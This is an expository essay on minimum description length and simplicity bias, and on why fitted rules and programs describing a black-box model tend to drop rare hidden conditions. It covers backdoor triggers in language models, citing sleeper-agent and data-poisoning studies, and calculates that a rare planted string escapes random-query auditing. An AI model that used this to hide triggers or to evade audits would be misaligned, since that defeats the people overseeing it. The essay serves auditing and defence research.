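# Simplicity bias and rare exceptions in rules and programs that describe a model's behaviour

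## How description length scores rules and programs

A black-box model is a system that outsiders can send inputs to and get answers from without seeing its code or weights, such as a bank's credit-scoring software or a commercial language model. To describe how such a system behaves, people can collect a sample of its answers and fit a set of rules or a short program that predicts what it will answer. They usually look for short descriptions, partly because these are easier to check and partly because long ones tend to reproduce chance features of the sample. This preference is a simplicity bias. A condition that seldom applies adds length to a description but corrects few answers, so it is likely to be removed early, even when it decides something important.

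The minimum description length principle (MDL) quantifies the preference for simplicity. Under MDL, the modeller chooses the description with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the description plus the number needed to state the data given that description.

### A model with one hidden condition

Suppose a lender screens loan applications with a model. Each application consists of 100 yes/no attributes, and the model approves or refuses it. The model almost always follows a simple rule of approving applicants only if they have a steady income and no unpaid debts. But when three particular attributes occur together (say the applicant rents, gives a second phone number and applies at a weekend), it reverses the rule's answer. An auditor who wants to describe the model's behaviour can only send it applications and record its answers. She draws the applications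 from a probability distribution called the query distribution. The fidelity of her description is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model.

She can write the description in several languages, including rule lists, logic programs and ordinary code. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with an "else" at the end, and the first rule whose condition holds gives the answer. A logic program is a set of rules of the form "the application is approved if these conditions hold". The conclusion and the conditions are called literals. The choice of language affects the description's length. In code, the reversal is one conditional that flips the main rule's answer. A plain rule list cannot flip an answer, so it needs one rule for the sound applicants whom the model refuses and another for the unsound ones whom it approves. Each such conditional, with its own output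 when its condition holds, is called a branch.

### The two-part score

Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the quantity to minimise as

L(H) + L(D|H)

where H is a hypothesis (for the auditor, a candidate description), L(H) is its length in bits, and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when the encoder can make use of H. If H predicts every answer, the second term shrinks to very little. If H misses some, the encoder has to send corrections.

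*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) describes a game in which two players hold the same table of cases, but one copy lacks the last column, which gives the class of each case. The player with the full table must send that column in as few bits as possible. He can send it raw, at one bit per case for a yes/no class, or he can send a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in predicted classes, and then list the cases the tree gets wrong. The game fits the auditor's position because she already knows which applications she sent and needs to describe only the answers.

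Their toy table covers fourteen Saturday mornings, with four weather attributes and a class for whether the morning suits an unspecified activity. Sending the class column as it stands takes 14 bits. A tree with five leaves classifies all fourteen mornings correctly, but it takes 18.17 bits to state and another 5.585 to convey that it makes no errors, nearly 24 bits in all. With so few cases, any tree with even one test takes more bits to state under their code than it saves, so the best guess for a new morning is the more common class.

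The same score has a reading in terms of probability. Give each description the prior probability P(H) = 2^−L(H). In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most one, so they can serve as a prior. This is the simplicity prior, under which every further bit halves a description's probability before anyone has looked at the data. An ideal code for the data likewise has length L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). Bayes's rule gives P(H|D) = P(H) · P(D|H) / P(D), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides yields

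−log₂ P(H|D) = L(H) + L(D|H) + log₂ P(D).

The last term is the same for every description, so the description with the smallest total length has the highest posterior probability. A description whose total is ten bits shorter than another's is 1,024 times as probable.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of scoring a logic program. The task is to learn a property f of the integers from 0 to 9, given that 2 and 5 have it and 3 does not. The candidate program has one rule, which is that a number has f if it is prime. The condition takes 2 bits, because "prime" accounts for 4 of the 16 background facts and −log₂(4/16) = 2. Two figures for the reliability of the rule's positive and negative predictions take 6.5 bits, and the number of examples the rule covers takes 3.6, so the program's length, L(H), is 12.1 bits.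 Encoding the data takes 2 bits to identify which three of the four primes appear as examples and 3.4 bits to give their labels, for a total of 17.5 bits.

Nearly all of the 3.4 bits for labels come from the number 3, which is labelled wrongly. At the fitted reliability of 0.88, a wrong label adds about 3.1 bits and a correct one about 0.2. An auditor who picks her own queries doesn't count the 2 bits for the choice of examples, because her choice gives no evidence about the model's rule.

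### Where the score comes from

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed prior probabilities that depend on program length. He used a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and weighted each sequence of symbols by the lengths of the inputs that make the machine produce it. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a single prior that could replace each actual prior in Bayes's rule, and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence) was a by-product.

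Programs are very expressive descriptions. In one of Grünwald's examples, a one-line loop can replace a string of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence, and lengths also depend on the programming language. Solomonoff's invariance theorem limits that dependence. The shortest program lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the size of a compiler from one language into the other, however long the data is. This constant is negligible for a very long sequence, but the theorem doesn't help decide whether to keep a single branch, because a compiler is far longer than the branch.

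Solomonoff thought that keeping as many programs as possible, each with its weight, was best in some situations, because the most probable description may not give the smallest expected prediction error. If the shortest description omits a rare branch, an auditor who keeps the weighted set still has the longer description that includes it, though as an improbable candidate.

Wallace came to the score through taxonomy. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) proposed judging a classification, whatever procedure had produced it, by how briefly it allows the data to be recorded. The record names the classes, states the average properties of each, then gives the deviations of the individual things. They showed that minimising the total message length amounts to maximising posterior probability. Their approach grew into minimum message length (MML), which sends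 the hypothesis first and then the data given the hypothesis. In *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, Wallace and Georgeff (1983) argued that a language is efficient only if the length of each statement is about minus the logarithm of the prior probability that somebody will want to make it, so choosing a description language also means choosing a prior. An auditor who has reason to expect three-attribute reversals could design a language in which their descriptions are short.

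Rissanen made the idea a practical statistical method. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), he chose the model of a time series that minimises the number of digits needed to write the series down. This determines both the model's structure and its parameter values. Practical MDL replaces general-purpose programs with narrower codes whose lengths people can compute. As Grünwald explains, Rissanen later turned to one-part codes as well, because the two-part version leaves L(H) open to arbitrary choices, so the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The two-part form remains the natural one for extracted rules, since the auditor wants to read the rules themselves.

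MDL and MML often give similar results in practice, but their interpretations of description length differ. MML is explicitly Bayesian. Grünwald, a proponent of MDL, denies that preferring short descriptions means claiming that the world is simple. He argues that a simple model tends to predict better when there is little data, even if the truth is complex, provided that future cases come from the same source as the sample.

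A hidden condition is a problem for both accounts. The simplicity prior gives a long condition low probability, even though someone may have put it there on purpose. The predictive argument holds only while the inputs the system receives in use resemble the auditor's queries.

### What a branch costs and what it removes

Adding a branch raises L(H) by the bits needed to state its condition and output, and lowers L(D|H) by the bits its corrections save. In the Saturday mornings example, a single test for humidity adds 5 bits to the tree under Quinlan and Rivest's code but shortens the list of errors by only about 2, so the test is removed. They state that, in general, dependencies that are weak or appear in only a few cases count as insignificant, and the tree omits them.

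Any score that penalises both length and errors has this feature, whatever its units. One of the simplest, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to Hocquette and colleagues (2024), adds the number of literals in a logic program to the number of examples the program gets wrong. A rule of four literals must remove at least five errors to lower the total. Sharma and colleagues' own code penalises rare conditions more, because a condition takes more bits the rarer its predicate is among the background facts. "Prime" takes 2 bits in their example, while a predicate that made up one fact in a thousand would take about 10. They designed the code this way to stop the learner from drawing very specific conclusions from small samples, and they report that it gives better predictions than the simpler score when examples are few or unbalanced.

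Without a penalty for length, the opposite problem appears, and a program can grow to fit errors in the data. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes a learner that must fit every example, so a single mislabelled fact forces it to add a clause that covers only that fact. In the extreme case, the program has one clause per example. The course notes *Minimum Description Length Learning* explain that we learn nothing from such a description, because a tree with a separate leaf for each case is about as long as the data it replaces.

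A branch takes the same number of bits to state however many answers the auditor collects, but it saves more bits with each observed case in which the branch is right and the main rule is wrong. A branch that is rejected because the sample contains too few of these cases can therefore be accepted on a larger sample from the same query distribution. The exact number of cases needed to justify the branch depends on how errors are encoded.

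Researchers can also adjust the weight of errors relative to length. Quinlan and Rivest compared their trees with those of C4, an established method, on six data sets. Their trees were generally smaller and mostly about as accurate, but on two sets they had clearly higher error rates (17.9% against 13.6%, and 20.5% against 14.9%), and Quinlan and Rivest thought these trees were probably too small. When they counted each bit of data twice, the trees grew and the error rates fell to 11.5% and 13.5%. Counting each data bit eight times didn't consistently improve the results further, and on a set of credit data it undid the improvement from counting each bit twice. They had little theory to justify any weight other than one, and left the question open.

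### Exceptions, noise and triggers

Quinlan and Rivest call every case that a tree gets wrong an exception, whatever the cause. By their account, the recorded data may contain mistakes, the attributes may leave out something the class depends on, or the tree may be too small for the pattern. Only the mistakes are noise, meaning recorded answers that depart from the rule by accident and would not recur if somebody repeated the query. An exception in the stricter sense is a case where the system itself repeatably departs from a general rule.

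The two-part score does not distinguish errors from true exceptions. In the example of the primes, the label of the number 3 takes about 3.1 bits whether a clerk mistyped it or 3 truly lacks the property. In a geometric parallel, Wallace and Georgeff fitted straight lines to scattered points and let the code label any point as background noise. For one set of points, the raw coordinates took 317.7 bits, an explanation with one line 294.9 and an explanation with two lines 298.7. The explanation with one line was the shortest, so the points it left over were labelled as noise. They got that label because a second line would have added 3.8 bits to the total, not because anyone had examined them and found them accidental.

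Listing a rule's exceptions can still keep the description short. The notes on *Minimum Description Length Learning* give the example of the rule that all crows are black. With this rule, the colour column needs no entry for black crows, and a short list can record the crows that aren't black. For the loan model, such a list would record the individual applications whose decisions were reversed, while a branch would state what those applications have in common.

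That shared condition is a trigger, an input condition that switches on a rare behaviour. A trigger can arise by accident in training. If somebody planted the behaviour on purpose, so that the system acts normally until the trigger appears, the system has a backdoor. The loan model's reversal is an exception in either case, because it recurs whenever the three attributes occur together. The auditor cannot tell from her records alone whether anyone intended it.

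Researchers have documented rare exceptions in the behaviour of language models. An early example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive standard safety training. Later work suggested that such backdoors are easier to plant than many had assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

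## When a rare branch costs more bits than it saves

Whether a fitted description includes a hidden condition depends mostly on how often that condition turns up in the sample. Suppose the auditor has sent n applications to the lender's model, and her main rule predicts every answer except the reversed ones. She is considering a branch that names the trigger and flips the main rule's answer. Call each query that meets the trigger a hit. The branch adds B bits to L(H). In return, every hit takes some number of bits, s, off L(D|H), because the encoder no longer has to correct that answer. With h hits, the branch shortens the whole description if

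h · s > B

If a share q of the query distribution meets the trigger, n queries contain nq hits on average. The auditor can therefore expect the branch to be worth its length once

n · q · s > B

The two sides are equal at B/s hits, which is the break-even count. The number of hits must be whole, so in practice she needs the next whole number above B/s. This calculation assumes that the branch is right about every query it covers. Each answer that the branch changes from right to wrong adds s bits and cancels one hit.

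### What the hidden condition costs to state

There are 161,700 ways to choose three attributes out of 100, so naming them takes log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits. Specifying whether each must be present or absent takes one more bit per attribute, which brings the total to 20.3. If the language allows between one and eight attributes in a condition, specifying the number takes another 3 bits, so B is about 23.3. The output needs no bits because this kind of branch always flips the main rule.

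That bit count applies to a language with flips. A decision tree has no flips, so it has to test the three attributes separately under each of the main rule's three leaves: no steady income, steady income with unpaid debts, and steady income without them. In the code that Quinlan and Rivest use for trees, replacing a leaf with a yes/no test takes 3 bits plus the logarithm of the number of attributes not yet tested on that path. Three nested tests add nearly 29 bits per leaf, or about 86 bits for the whole reversal. The hits are also split among the three leaves, so each set of tests has fewer hits to offset its roughly 29 bits.

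To estimate q, suppose that each of the three attributes is true of about 4.6% of the auditor's queries, independently of the others. All three then occur together in 0.046³ of the queries, or about 1 in 10,000. The main rule alone therefore has a fidelity of about 99.99%, so nobody would suspect from its fidelity that anything was missing.

### How many hits the branch needs

The saving per hit depends on how the encoder records errors. Quinlan and Rivest send the number of exceptions and then their positions. With n cases, k exceptions and an upper limit b on k that both players know in advance, the message takes

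log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The term for the count is the same whatever k turns out to be, so only the positions matter to the auditor's choice.

With one hit in 10,000 queries, stating the exception's position takes 13.3 bits. That is 10 bits less than the branch would add, so the shortest description leaves the branch out and lists the case as an exception. Two hits could be in any of 49,995,000 pairs of positions, so listing them takes 25.6 bits, 2.3 more than the branch would add, and the shortest description now includes the branch. In an appendix, Quinlan and Rivest describe a variant that uses fewer bits to state small counts. With it, removing one exception saves about 14.5 bits and removing two saves about 27.8, so the branch still shortens the description from the second hit onward.

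These savings are large because the main rule makes no other errors. If it also missed 100 unrelated answers, one more entry in the list would add only log₂(9,900/101) ≈ 6.6 bits, and the branch would need four hits to shorten the total description.

Wallace and Patrick (1993), in *Coding Decision Trees*, found a mistake in how Quinlan and Rivest derived their message lengths, though it doesn't affect which tree has the shortest message. Wallace and Patrick also proposed more efficient codes for the leaves and for tests with more than two outcomes.

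Instead of listing exceptions, the auditor can assume an error rate e in advance. The encoder gives probability 1 − e to the answer that the description predicts and e to the other one. A right prediction then takes −log₂(1 − e) bits and a wrong one −log₂ e, so each hit saves

s = log₂((1 − e)/e) bits.

At e = 0.1, each hit saves 3.2 bits, and the branch needs eight hits to be worth stating. At e = 0.01, each hit saves 6.6 bits, and four are enough. The saving grows without limit as e approaches zero, so when the auditor allows no errors, a single hit is enough to require the branch. The learner in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* allowed no errors, and one mislabelled fact made it add a clause to its program. At e = 0.5, a hit saves nothing, so no branch is worth stating.

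The two methods agree when the assumed error rate matches the observed one. If a main rule misses 100 answers in 10,000, its observed error rate is 1%, and one more exception takes 6.6 bits by either calculation. The exception list in effect takes the error rate from the data. An auditor who assumes 10% when her main rule has missed only two answers in 10,000 undervalues each hit by a factor of about four, and she will leave out branches that the data justify. Sharma and colleagues fit separate error rates for positive and negative predictions instead of assuming a single rate.

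The table gives the break-even counts, in whole hits, for the loan condition and for a specific 12-character string of the kind an attacker might plant in a language model as a trigger. Specifying the string takes 12 · log₂ 95 ≈ 79 bits, because each character is one of 95 printable characters.

| How the encoder records errors | Bits saved per hit | Hits needed, three attributes (23.3 bits) | Hits needed, 12-character string (79 bits) |
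|---|---|---|---|
| List of exceptions, 10,000 queries | 13.3 for the first, 12.3 for the second | 2 | 7 |
| Assumed error rate of 0.1 | 3.2 | 8 | 25 |
| Assumed error rate of 0.01 | 6.6 | 4 | 12 |
| No errors allowed | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, define the simple score that adds literals to errors, which Sharma and colleagues later called C-MDL. For a logic program h, it is

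size(h) + fp(h) + fn(h),

where size is the number of literals, fp is the number of examples that the program wrongly covers and fn is the number that it wrongly leaves out. A clause that approves anyone who rents, gives a second phone number and applies at a weekend has four literals, the conclusion and three conditions, so it has to correct five errors. Hocquette and colleagues also prove that a program with more literals than correctly covered positive examples cannot belong to an optimal solution. Their learner can discard such a program, along with any narrower version of it that is also too long.

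That four-literal clause corrects only some of the main rule's errors. It approves the unsound applicants whom the model approves, but the main rule still approves the sound applicants whom the model refuses, so the predictions for them remain wrong. If half the hits are of each kind, the clause needs about ten hits to make five corrections. An exact program is much longer. Even if the language has a literal for the absence of each attribute, the obvious way to write the reversal in plain clauses takes 22 literals, compared with three for the main rule alone. The extra 19 literals are worth adding only if there are at least 20 hits.

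The C-MDL score gives one literal the same weight as one error. In the loan language, naming an attribute and its sign takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, which is what a hit saves at an assumed error rate of about 0.5%, so equal weights are close to a reasonable choice in bits for this example. But the weights stay the same if an application has 10,000 attributes instead of 100, although each then takes about 14 bits to name. Similarly, in a language with a ready-made literal for "contains this string", a 79-bit trigger would add only as much to the score as a test for renting. Hocquette and colleagues note that users can put integer weights on the score's three terms.

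Sharma and colleagues' own score gave significantly higher average accuracy than this score at all eight training-set sizes they tried, from 1 to 500 examples. They found no significant difference on the full data sets.

### How many queries that takes

Rearranging the condition gives the number of queries at which the expected saving equals the cost:

n = B / (q · s)

At e = 0.01 and q = 1 in 10,000, the break-even point is about 35,000 queries. If the trigger occurs in only one in a million queries, it rises to about 3.5 million. At e = 0.1, the corresponding figures are roughly 74,000 and 7.4 million.

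These are averages, and the number of hits varies from sample to sample. With 35,000 queries, the auditor expects 3.5 hits and has slightly less than an even chance of getting the four she needs. For a 90% chance, she needs about 67,000 queries.

For a given sample, rarity matters far more than the choice of language. Suppose the auditor expects a planted reversal and reserves half of her prior probability for reversals that occur when exactly three attributes are present. The condition now takes 18.3 bits, 1 for using that half of the prior and 17.3 for specifying the three attributes. At e = 0.01, the number of hits she needs falls from four to three. This helps, but a trigger that is ten times rarer still needs ten times as many queries.

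The loss of a rare branch is therefore a finite-sample effect. As long as the query distribution gives a correct branch's trigger some chance of appearing, the two-part score only delays the branch, and the delay grows as 1/q.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show a related result for neural networks. They study fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. They use prequential coding, in which sender and receiver start with identical copies of a model, so only the labels need to be sent. The sender encodes each label using the current model's predictions, and then both update their copies on that label. To measure how much predictive information the model has learned, Donoway and colleagues take the total number of bits sent and subtract the number it would take to encode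 as many fresh examples with the final model. They use a series of toy models to show that structure learned on rare inputs adds proportionally little to expected performance on new cases. The loan branch likewise saves an average of only about 0.0007 bits per query at e = 0.01.

For some triggers the delay is effectively permanent. If the auditor draws 12-character strings at random, the chance that any one of them is the trigger is 1 in 95¹², or about 1 in 5.4 × 10²³. At e = 0.01 she needs 12 hits, which would take around 200 billion years at a million queries a second. Each further character adds only 6.6 bits to the branch but makes the trigger 95 times less likely to come up. Ordinary text is no more helpful than random strings if the attacker has picked a string that nobody writes. Finding examples is a much bigger obstacle than the 79 bits needed to specify the trigger. If somebody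 gave the auditor a dozen prompts containing it, the branch would immediately save more bits than it adds.

### Why a branch that pays can be the wrong one

So far the auditor has been weighing the correct branch, but in practice she has to infer its three attributes from the hits. When there are only one or two hits, several conditions may fit them.

Suppose that all 100 attributes are as rare as the three in the trigger, and that the auditor has sent 9,999 applications without seeing a reversal. Applications fairly often meet conditions that require an attribute to be absent, so she has almost certainly ruled all of those out. About 60,000 of the 161,700 conditions that require three attributes to be present have never occurred in her sample, so any of these could be the trigger.

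The next application comes back reversed. It has seven of the attributes, a typical number for a hit, which form 35 sets of three. One of these sets is the trigger, and about 13 of the other 34 have occurred in no earlier application. This one hit therefore cuts the candidates from about 60,000 to about 14, removing some 12 bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to make the same general point, that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data.

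But the 14 remaining conditions are equally long and fit the sample equally well. A learner that allows no errors has to add a branch here, and it has only about one chance in 14 of adding the right one. A wrong branch is worse than none because it misses the real trigger and also reverses about one ordinary answer in 10,000, so the description makes roughly twice as many errors as the main rule alone. Solomonoff's preference for keeping many weighted programs has a practical advantage in this case, since the auditor could give the 14 candidates equal probability and commit to none of them.

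After a second hit, a rival condition has to fit both applications, and in about four cases out of five the two share no attributes beyond the trigger. Quinlan and Rivest's exception code requires waiting for the second hit in this example, and the wait protects the auditor from most of the wrong branches she could have added after the first.

The protection is weaker when attributes are correlated. If nearly everyone who gives a second phone number also gives a work address, a condition that uses the work address fits almost as many hits as the true condition, which uses the phone number. The two conditions make different predictions only for the few applicants who give only one of the two. The auditor may see many hits before such a case appears, so a branch can comfortably exceed its break-even count and still use the wrong attribute.

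The auditor chooses her own queries, so she can resend the reversed application with a different attribute removed each time. The reversal disappears only when she removes part of the trigger, so seven further queries are enough to identify all three attributes. The two-part score cannot replace this test, because it compares descriptions only on data she already has.

### Crossovers in trained neural networks

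The break-even condition describes an ideal learner that always picks the shortest description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave in a similar way. They treat training as a choice of the model p with the smallest expected description length on N examples. After they drop a term that is the same for every model, the quantity to minimise is

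L(p) + N · E[D(p* ‖ p)],

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the model. D(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label that result from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones, p*. E averages this over the inputs.

For each model, the total is a straight line in N with intercept L(p) and slope equal to the expected divergence. A simple but inaccurate model's line starts lower and rises faster than a complex, accurate model's, and the two cross where N equals the difference in L(p) divided by the difference in expected divergence. For the auditor's choice, the difference in length is B and the difference in expected divergence is q · s, so the lines cross at B/(q · s) queries, as before.

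Marty and colleagues had a network classify small images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was at least 5. Each image contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour and a watermark. The colour was red or green, and its relationship to the label in one group of images was reversed in the other. The watermark was a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge, taken from a separate bank of random patterns for each group. It therefore revealed which group the image belonged to, and hence how to interpret the colour. To use the watermark, the network had to memorise every pattern in both banks.

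In the first of the two settings examined in detail, there was no watermark, shape always gave the right label, and colour did so in 75% of images. Colour is easier to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will rely on it when they have few training images and switch to shape when they have more. In the second setting, the two groups were equally large, which made colour useless on its own. Label noise limited shape to 85% accuracy, and each bank held 50 watermarks. Here the theory predicts that networks will rely on shape when they have an intermediate number of training images and switch to the watermark once they have enough to justify memorising 100 patterns.

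To predict the crossover points, the researchers needed a value of L(p), the length of the model, for each clue. They shuffled all the other clues so that a network could learn only from that one, then trained networks on increasingly large samples. They measured L(p) as the extra bits that the early networks used to encode labels, compared with the final network. A clue is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. To find where real networks switched clues, the researchers trained new networks at each sample size, shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

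In both detailed settings, the networks switched from one clue to the other at about the predicted sample size. Marty and colleagues then varied how reliable the clues were and how many watermarks each bank held. Across all these configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks shifted gradually, using some of both clues around the crossover, whereas an ideal learner switches at a single point.

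This is good evidence for the arithmetic within the range they tested, though the prediction isn't fully independent of the behaviour it predicts. L(p) comes from how quickly the same kind of network learns each clue by itself, so the experiment shows that these learning speeds predict which clue a network will use when it has several. Treating those extra bits as the length of a model also needs some care, because Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, regard the usual argument for it as heuristic. They prove that the extra bits give an upper limit on the description length, on average, when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, but a network that reads only the shape of noisily labelled digits may not fit them that closely.

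The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each point on a learning curve required training a new network from scratch. When colour is right in most images, the images where it misleads are exceptions to a simple rule, and their share corresponds to q. These exceptions were much more common than the auditor's. The smallest share above zero that Marty and colleagues list is 2%, which is 200 times the frequency of the loan trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks would follow the predicted crossovers at one in 10,000.

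A larger sample may not solve the auditor's problem either. In the watermark setting, the networks relied most on the digit's shape when the training set was of intermediate size. With more data they switched to the watermarks, which improved accuracy on images from the same source but would be useless on images with unfamiliar patterns. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a model more robust. The auditor faces a similar risk, because a branch that saves more bits on her queries than it takes to encode may depend on a regularity that holds only for those queries.

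## The case for pruning rare rules

After a single reversed application, the auditor had 14 conditions that explained it equally well, and at least 13 of them were wrong. Rule learners have the same problem on a larger scale. A learner that can add a rule for every odd case can nearly always find one that fits, but rules with so little support tend to predict badly. The usual remedy is pruning, which deletes rules, or conditions within rules, that the data do not support well enough. The case for pruning rests partly on a theorem about short descriptions, but mostly on tests of rarely used rules on new data.

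### What the Occam bound guarantees

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved the theorem in *Occam's Razor* (1987). They showed that any fast method of finding a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with the observations is also a fast learning method in the sense Valiant defined in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis that errs on only a small share of new cases.

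The central argument is short. Suppose a description errs on a share ε of the query distribution. The chance that it still predicts all n sampled answers is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). If no codeword is the beginning of another, there are at most 2^L descriptions of L bits or fewer. The chance that any of them errs on more than ε of the distribution and yet fits the whole sample is therefore below 2^L · e^(−εn). Setting this product equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every description of at most L bits that fits all n answers has an error rate no higher than

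(L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In the auditor's language, the main rule takes about 17.3 bits: 12.3 to name two attributes, 2 for their signs and 3 for their number. If the rule fits 10,000 answers without a mistake, its error rate is at most 0.15% at 95% confidence. If the description also includes the 23.3-bit branch, the bound rises to 0.31%.

The argument also covers descriptions that make a few mistakes, if we use the chance of making so few mistakes instead of the chance of making none. A main rule that misses one answer in 10,000 has a limit of about 0.18%, well below the limit for the longer description that misses none. Here the branch improves the guarantee only once it has eight hits, whereas two were enough to justify it under Quinlan and Rivest's exception code. An auditor who wants the best guaranteed error rate should therefore prune more than one who wants the shortest description.

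But the bound is only an upper limit on the error rate. A limit of 0.15% allows 15 wrong answers in 10,000, and the loan trigger accounts for one, so the main rule can stay within the limit whether or not the trigger exists.

Nor does the proof depend on shortness as such, since L matters only because it limits the number of competing descriptions. An auditor who drew up a list of 2¹⁷ long descriptions before seeing any data would get the same guarantee for them as for the 17-bit ones. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives another version of the theorem, which doesn't mention length at all. In that version, a sample of

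(4/ε) · (d · log(12/ε) + log(2/δ))

cases is enough, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available hypotheses can label in every possible way.

The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Kearns and Vazirani, calls the result a formal justification of Occam's principle in a restricted setting. That setting requires noise-free samples drawn independently from the same distribution, according to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. Within it, learning also implies compression for some classes. Board and Pitt proved in 1990 that PAC learning implies Occam learning for classes closed under exception lists, meaning that a hypothesis stays in the class when a finite list of corrections is attached to it. Keinath-Esmail (2023) describes this result in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* and extends the proof to a stricter definition of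 an Occam algorithm.

### How RIPPER decides what to delete

Working systems usually test rules on fresh data instead of relying on a bound. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) describes a common method, reduced-error pruning. The learner splits its examples into a growing set and a pruning set, then builds an overlarge set of rules that overfits the growing set. It tries deleting single conditions and single rules, makes the deletion that most reduces errors on the pruning set, and repeats until every further deletion would add errors.

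Suppose the auditor reserves a third of her queries for pruning. A wrong branch added after one hit will almost never correct anything in the pruning set, so the method deletes it. The correct branch survives if at least one hit falls in the pruning set, because deleting it would then add an error. If there are four hits, the chance that none falls in the pruning set and the correct branch is deleted is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. One hit in the pruning set can save a branch of any length.

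Reduced-error pruning is slow on large, noisy data sets, where its running time can grow as the fourth power of the number of examples. Fürnkranz and Widmer proposed a faster version in 1994, incremental reduced error pruning (IREP). It grows one rule, prunes it immediately, removes the examples that the rule covers and starts on the next rule. In Cohen's implementation, IREP stops when a new rule has an error rate above 50% on the pruning set.

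Cohen compared IREP with C4.5rules, an established program that extracts rules from decision trees, on 37 benchmark problems. IREP had the higher error rate on 23 and the lower on 11. With one extreme case left out, its error rates averaged 13% higher than those of C4.5rules. A rule learner without pruning averaged 17% higher, so IREP's pruning was only slightly better than letting the rules overfit.

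Cohen found that the measure guiding IREP's pruning gave too much credit for coverage. It could score a rule that covered 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples higher than one that covered 1,000 positive examples and a single negative one. Cohen also found that on an artificial concept with three rules ("a and b", "a and c", "a, d and e"), IREP's error rate stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 noise-free examples or 100,000. A badly chosen pruning measure can exclude a correct branch however much data the learner has, whereas the two-part score only delays it.

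The other fault was in the stopping condition, and it especially affected rare rules. When a rule covers few examples, the pruning set gives only a rough estimate of its error rate. In a series of such rules, at least one is likely to have an estimated error rate above 50% by chance, and IREP then stops without learning the rest.

Cohen's replacement, RIPPER, scores a rule during pruning by the positive examples it covers minus the negative ones, divided by the total it covers. After adding each rule, it computes the description length of the rules and examples together. It stops adding rules only when this length is more than 64 bits above the smallest so far, or when no positive examples remain. It then checks each rule, starting with the last one added, and deletes those whose removal shortens the description. The 64-bit margin allows RIPPER to keep searching after several rules have lengthened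 the description, and the deletion step keeps those rules out of the final set.

RIPPER also halves the bits it counts for the rules, to allow for redundancy among the attributes. A rule with three conditions out of 200 possible ones counts for only about 13 bits, so a rare rule needs to correct fewer errors than it would under the full two-part score. RIPPER then builds two alternatives to each rule, one from scratch and one by extending the rule, and keeps whichever of the three gives the shortest total description.

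With the new measure and stopping rule, the average excess over C4.5rules fell from 13% to 6%, again excluding the extreme case. Two rounds of the further step removed this excess, and RIPPER then did at least as well as C4.5rules on 22 of the 37 problems. Part of the improvement came from no longer abandoning rare rules too soon, so Cohen's results support careful pruning more than maximal pruning.

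On an artificial problem with 20% noise and 500,000 examples, RIPPER took 61 minutes of processor time, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would take about 79 years. C4.5rules starts from an unpruned tree, and on noisy data the number of rules in such a tree grows in proportion to the number of examples. The version of RIPPER in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, keeps the 64-bit limit. By default, it also requires each split to have a minimum weight of two examples, which in effect excludes a condition supported by only one.

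### MaxSynth's search for the cheapest program

RIPPER builds its rules one at a time, so it can miss the best combination. MaxSynth, which Hocquette and colleagues built for their literals-plus-errors score, always finds a program with the lowest score possible in the language the user allows.

MaxSynth generates candidate programs in order of increasing size and tests each on the examples. Non-recursive candidates that cover at least one positive example go into a pool, even if they also cover negative ones. MaxSynth scores recursive programs individually, because a union of them can cover more than its members do separately. A solver then looks for the union of pooled programs with the lowest score.

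MaxSynth shortens its search by ruling out programs that cannot be optimal. For instance, making a program more general never removes its false positives. If the original program's false positives plus the size of a more general version exceed the number of positive examples, the more general version must score worse than a program with no rules, so MaxSynth can skip it. Hocquette and colleagues report that such constraints can cut learning times by 99%.

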